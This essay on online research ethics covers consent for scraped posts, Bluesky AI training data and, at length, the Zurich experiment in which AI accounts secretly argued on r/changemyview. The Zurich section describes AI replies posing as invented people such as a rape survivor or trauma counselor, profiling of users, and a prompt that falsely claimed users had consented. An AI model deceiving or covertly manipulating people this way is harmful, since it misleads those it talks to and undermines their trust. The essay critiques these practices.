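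The authors admit that some readers will be frustrated that they don't say clearly when researchers may break the terms. They ask researchers to judge each case based on the purpose of the research, the kind of data and what users expect. This leaves much of the decision to researchers, who have an interest in finding their own study acceptable. Fiesler returned to the subject in a column in *Research Ethics* (Zimmer, Fiesler and Vitak, 2026). The column starts from the difference between ethics and law. Stealing is illegal and almost always wrong, but ethics classes still discuss whether a person may steal to feed the poor.

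### "Data is people"

Fiesler sums up her position as "data is people". The 2020 paper takes this idea from a 2017 set of rules for research with large datasets by Zook and colleagues, who advise researchers to assume that all data are people until proven otherwise. In her lecture slides, Fiesler called the claim that "'publicness' is not the only context that matters" her "research ethics hill to die on". She also wants researchers to consider what kind of data they are collecting, what they will do with it, who they themselves are, and what the users expect.

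One slide shows a plea for help from a 19-year-old with HIV who can't afford healthy food. Anyone could have read such a post, but a study that quoted it could bring it to readers its author never had in mind. Another slide cites a review of medical papers that used Twitter data, which found that 72% of the papers quoted at least one tweet and that the quotation led back to the user 84% of the time. The harm can be more serious in fan communities, which Fiesler studied with Brianna Dym. One fan told them that some members can be themselves only online, because their families would throw them out or they could even be killed if people found out who they were.

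The main practical objection is that researchers who collect millions of posts cannot get consent from everyone who wrote them. In 2024 Failla and Rossetti published the complete posting histories of more than four million users of Bluesky, a site similar to Twitter. The dataset contains 235 million posts, according to beSpacific's *Two Hundred Million Bluesky posts scrapped by 2 different groups*. Most of those users would probably have ignored a request for consent, and a dataset limited to those who replied would no longer represent the site. Fiesler and Proferes themselves acknowledged that research based on consent always leaves out the people who would refuse it.

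In a 2008 article discussed in the terms-of-service paper, Allen, Burk and Ess argued that even finding out whether each site permits collection could be too burdensome and undermine research. They thought the benefits to society probably outweighed the small load on a website's servers, and suggested that such burdens could be one reason to exempt online research from informed consent. Fiesler and colleagues answer that this calculation is more about harm to the platform than harm to its users.

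The objection is right about very large datasets, but the Twitter survey suggests that people also mind studies of these least. Only 21% were uncomfortable with a study of millions of tweets, against 47% for a study of a few dozen. A researcher who wants to quote 30 tweets about an illness can easily write to 30 people. So a workable rule would be to ask permission before quoting or closely examining individuals, especially on sensitive subjects, and to rely on public notice, anonymity and a way to opt out when the study only counts words across millions of posts. But as Fiesler and Proferes pointed out, people can sometimes be identified in a very large dataset too.

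### Training data for AI

In November 2024, Daniel van Strien of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, released a million Bluesky posts for machine learning research. The dataset included who had written each post and when. Hundreds of people complained that he had taken their posts without permission. According to 404 Media, he removed the data within hours and apologized for having "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

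In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, Yan replied that van Strien hadn't stolen or even scraped anything, because the posts were public and Bluesky offers a feed of them that anyone may use. He was right about the access, but Fiesler had rejected this reasoning in the case of Samaritans Radar. People who post publicly don't necessarily accept every use of their posts.

Fiesler responded to the dispute in a series of Bluesky posts, which beSpacific quotes. She told users that researchers had been using their social media content "without your consent for a LONG time", and not just for AI. She then recalled the 2016 survey, in which most Twitter users had no idea this was happening, and wrote, "But when they found out… they cared."

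The survey covered only academic studies of tweets, so it can't show how people feel about AI training. Respondents were fairly relaxed about computers analyzing millions of posts, which is roughly what training involves. But Fiesler also asks who is using the data and for what, and those considerations could easily lead to a different conclusion when a company is building a commercial product.

Asking for consent is also harder here than in ordinary research, because a model may have uses that nobody foresaw when its developers collected the data. Hugging Face's *I Clicked "I Agree", But What Am I Really Consenting To?* gives the example of an actor who agrees to record an audiobook and whose voice an AI system later uses to endorse a politician. Asking could also change the data. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) warn that people who agree to AI training may differ from those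 who refuse, and that telling people about the training may change how they behave.

The gentler remedies that Fiesler and Proferes suggested for Twitter research, such as offering to remove a tweet afterwards, work badly once someone has trained a model on it. In her slides, Fiesler uses the term "ethical debt" for the consequences of ignoring possible harms now and assuming they can be fixed later. Van Strien could take down his dataset the same day, but a developer who has trained a model on someone's posts may have no practical way to remove them from it.

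## Is ethics approval enough when researchers test AI on people without telling them?

The Reddit experiment, like Facebook's, changed what people saw online, which collecting old posts doesn't do. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people in one of Reddit's separately run discussion forums, without telling the users, the forum's moderators or the company. They said that an ethics committee had approved the study and that a researcher had checked every comment before it appeared.

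### Arguing with r/changemyview

The researchers chose r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards its author a point called a delta. The forum's rules forbid AI-generated comments, and the researchers later admitted breaking those rules.

The team described its method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft that it never published. Software selected new posts and assigned each at random to one of three kinds of reply. AI models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. For the personalized replies, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location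 and politics. The instructions to this model falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. Some claimed to be people who didn't exist. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that, in a discussion of sexual violence against men, posed as a male survivor of statutory rape. Others posed as a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement or a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators also found one posing as a trauma counselor.

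The draft compares the share of AI replies that won a delta with the share for people's direct replies to posts:

| Type of reply | What the AI had to work with | Won a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | The post and guesses about the poster | 18% |
| Generic | The post only | 17% |
| Community-aligned | The post and training on past winning comments | 9% |
| Human | – | 3% |

These numbers are some evidence that AI can argue very well, but weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but dropped more than half of them because someone had deleted them. If the people who wrote the deleted posts were harder to persuade, dropping them made the AI look better. The draft doesn't say whether the human figure also leaves out deleted posts, and it doesn't mention the invented identities. A made-up story about surviving rape can persuade people in a way that an honest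 commenter can't, so the experiment measured willingness to lie along with skill at arguing. The profiling made almost no difference to how persuasive the AI was.

The researchers also reported that no user had suspected the accounts of using AI, and warned that networks of bots could blend into online communities. But Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, although the order of events is unclear.

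### Fiesler's response

After the experiment, the researchers contacted the moderators and asked to tell the forum's members about it. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused. After more than a month of discussion, the moderators announced the experiment themselves on April 26, 2025.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Fiesler's response on Bluesky, where she called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". She said that manipulating people in online communities through deception and without consent was not "low risk", and that the discussion under the moderators' announcement showed it had done harm. She later told a reporter that the Facebook experiment paled in comparison. In The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation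 I Have Ever Seen* (2025), she said people had been upset about that experiment too, but "this felt a lot more personal".

The Zurich experiment was more personal than Facebook's. Facebook withheld real posts from hundreds of thousands of people, while the Zurich researchers used accounts to post false ones addressed to individuals, some of whom they had profiled. The forum's members called the experiment "violating" and "shameful". Their comments are good evidence of distress, but not of how many of the four million users felt it. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, pointed to a harm that doesn't depend on how anyone felt about the study. People may stop trusting that they are talking to other people, and a forum for changing minds may not survive that.

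One reader of Retraction Watch's article questioned the harm, asking why it mattered who had written a persuasive comment when everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym. Another wrote that their willingness to change their mind online depends on feeling that they are talking to a person. The second argument is better when applied to the invented identities, because a claim like "I work at a domestic violence shelter" is persuasive when readers assume the writer has seen what happens there.

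The researchers argued that AI persuasion matters so much to society that they had to study it even if they broke the forum's rules. They said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, and that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people who meet malicious bots in real life don't know about them either. The university at first told the moderators that the project yielded important insights and that risks such as trauma were minimal, so stopping publication would be disproportionate. But the draft reports no attempt to measure distress, and the human checks meant to prevent it had let through the comment in which the AI posed as a rape survivor.

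### Would a US board have allowed it?

Fiesler added that in the United States the study would have needed a waiver of consent, which is very hard to get. She is right that a study under the Common Rule would have needed one, since the researchers deliberately intervened in people's conversations. Her claim that a waiver is very hard to get is a prediction about how a review board would apply the waiver conditions.

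The study would probably have met some of the conditions for waiving consent. Nobody could test a disguised AI on people who knew which replies it had written, and the researchers planned to tell the community afterwards. It would have been much harder to show that the risk was minimal. Users of r/changemyview argue with strangers every day, some of whom surely lie, and a board would have had to accept that a fabricated account of sexual abuse, posted where real survivors might answer it, was no worse than what they ordinarily meet. It would also have had to find that the study did not harm the rights of people who had chosen a forum that bans AI comments. Michelle Meyer thought a board could not have waived consent altogether even for the Facebook experiment, which involved no false statements to its subjects.

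The bioethicist Samia Hurst gave a similar list of requirements in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She would have checked first that the risks were no greater than those of daily life, then that no other method could answer the question, and finally that the knowledge was valuable enough to justify doing the experiment without consent. She noted that the experiment could have humiliated people, or upset them with something the AI wrote.

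Fiesler's prediction seems right for the study as the researchers ran it. A version without invented identities or profiling, and with the moderators' agreement, would have had a better chance.

### What the Zurich committee advised

The draft says that the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study. The university's own account makes this sound generous. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers three pieces of advice:

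- justify the approach better
- inform participants as much as possible
- comply fully with the platform's rules.

The researchers told participants nothing during the experiment and knowingly broke the forum's rules. They could do so because the committee's assessments are recommendations with no legal force. Unlike a US review board, the committee cannot reject a study.

In a complaint quoted by Search Engine Journal, the moderators also said that the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, but that the researchers switched to personalized ones during the experiment without asking for another review. If this is accurate, the committee never assessed the most intrusive part of the study.

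The university formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. They apologized and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university announced an inquiry into the project and its review process, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin.

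Stricter review would have helped in the Reddit experiment, because the committee had noticed the main problems and given sensible advice. The experiment is therefore a weak example of a study that did harm despite proper approval. It better supports the narrower complaint that researchers can treat a committee's involvement as permission and ignore the advice they don't like.

### When a study passes and still does harm

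Fiesler's doubts about review boards go beyond enforcement. Pater, Fiesler and Zimmer (2022), in *No Humans Here*, set them out in a memo from the review board of a fictional American university. In the memo, a machine learning researcher, Dr. Smith, helps a county health department find COVID-19 outbreaks by analyzing public posts on RoundHere, a neighborhood social network. Smith's lab uses the site's API as the site allows. The lab doesn't contact anyone, so it decides the project isn't human subjects research and doesn't consult the board.

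The project works, and the county uses it for over a year. Then a journal asks for the data, and the lab publishes it along with its software's guesses about users' identities and emotional states. A student at another university, who needs a paper before applying for jobs, uses the data to map predicted political views by neighborhood. Someone else adds predicted race, sexual orientation and mental health. Users of the message board 8chan publicly identify some of the people in the data. Businesses refuse to serve neighborhoods with high predicted infection rates.

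The board reviews all this afterwards and concludes that it would have had no authority over Smith's project, because the lab had not interacted with anyone, the posts were public, and the names were pseudonyms that nobody could "readily" trace. Federal rules also bar it from considering the long-range effects of applying research, so it can't count the later events against the study. University policy even prevents it from offering general ethical advice.

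A made-up case can't show how often this happens, and its authors arranged for nearly everything to go wrong. But each step is plausible, and they had real cases in mind. In one, researchers tried to insert malicious code into Linux, the widely used operating system. A review board cleared the study afterwards, although many people in the Linux community considered it harmful. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes another example. The psychologist Minna Lyons and her colleagues said they had ethical approval for their study of an online community, but they retracted the paper after extensive complaints and apologized for the distress it had caused.

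Pater and her coauthors want researchers to think through possible harms themselves, with help from their own field. Their examples include advisory boards of community members, conferences that require authors to discuss the effects of their work, and datasets that researchers share only on request. Sharing data only on request would have made things harder for the student with the map, but Pater and her coauthors admit that it also lets researchers shut out rivals. They do not ask for ethics boards to have wider powers. They mention the worry that these boards already spend too much effort on paperwork, and that having them judge speculative harms to society could discourage research and distract them from the riskiest studies.

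This approach relies on the people with the most to gain from a study. The Zurich researchers checked every comment, so they had presumably thought about harm, but they still went ahead. But *No Humans Here* argues that such controversies often reflect poor training and unclear norms rather than bad character. They can also be hard on the researchers. One member of the Zurich team told a colleague that they were receiving "dozens of death threats".

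Norms for studying Reddit are underdeveloped. Retraction Watch cites a 2021 study that found only 13.9% of the Reddit papers it examined mentioned an institutional review board or something similar. Fiesler and several colleagues reviewed the ethics of this research in *Remember the Human* (2024). General rules are hard to write because the site has more than 100,000 active forums, and people's experience of it depends heavily on which ones they use, as one of her collaborators explains in PRIM&R's *Discussion Guide and Transcript*. A review board may know the federal regulations well but nothing about the customs of r/changemyview. The forum's moderators know those customs, so researchers have good reason to consult them first.

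Skipping this work adds to what Fiesler calls ethical debt. She modeled the term on technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves when they release hasty code and plan to fix it later. The harm from ethical debt often falls on other people. In the fictional memo, RoundHere's users lose their privacy while Smith's lab wins a research award. On Reddit, volunteer moderators had to deal with an experiment they had never agreed to host.

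Fiesler returned to the case in July 2025. *The Ethics of Consent* (Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer, 2025) places it among problems that human-computer interaction researchers were already discussing, including the use of bots as undercover participants and how to debrief people after very large experiments.

### Could they have asked first?

The Zurich researchers' strongest argument is that a realistic test requires unaware subjects. In their draft, they object that many earlier studies used paid volunteers who knew that researchers were watching them. But studies with willing participants have still been informative. Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin told The Atlantic that the finding of strong AI persuasion "jibes with what laboratory experiments have found". In one experiment, people who believed in conspiracy theories agreed to chat with an AI, and about a quarter of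 them gave up their belief after three exchanges. OpenAI had also tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, without posting anything to the forum.

A larger experiment from November 2026 comes closer to what the Zurich team wanted. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

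The experiment shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion for weeks among people who have enrolled in a study. But enrollment doesn't settle whether they consented. The covert group can't have known exactly what the chatbot was doing, and a person may agree to try a chatbot without agreeing to two months of hidden persuasion. Whether a design like this respects people depends on what researchers tell participants beforehand and at the end.

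Two smaller studies show how researchers can keep part of a study secret from people who know they are in one, then tell them later. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people who had given informed consent debated a chatbot while wearing virtual reality headsets, unaware at first that it could adapt to their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told them about the sensing partway through and debriefed them at the end. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people took advice from an AI agent with a hidden incentive, which the researchers explained to them afterwards.

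None of this fully replaces an experiment on a real forum. Commenting on other studies of chatbot persuasion, experts at Science Media Centre Spain noted that volunteers select themselves, that payment and a briefing make the situation less natural, and that a conversation with a known chatbot differs from a political campaign. The deception was also different. Velez and colleagues' participants used a chatbot that covertly tried to persuade them, while posters on r/changemyview had openly asked for persuasion but didn't know a machine was doing it. The small effect of covert argument in the 2026 experiment therefore doesn't contradict the large one in the Zurich draft. A study that enrolls individual chatbot users also can't show whether a community would notice bots or how onlookers would respond to them.

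Some of this could still be studied with permission. One reader of Retraction Watch's article borrowed an idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argued that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing the details. Researchers could ask a forum's members whether they would accept some undisclosed AI comments during a certain period, or start a new forum where everyone knows bots may take part. Members would probably read more suspiciously and award the AI fewer deltas. The reader expected most of r/changemyview's members to refuse, but didn't think that excused the researchers from asking.

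The moderators might have been more open to a different design. They keep a list of studies the forum has taken part in, and one told Retraction Watch that they were "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who approach them beforehand. But the moderator said they could not accept researchers who manipulate members instead of observing them.
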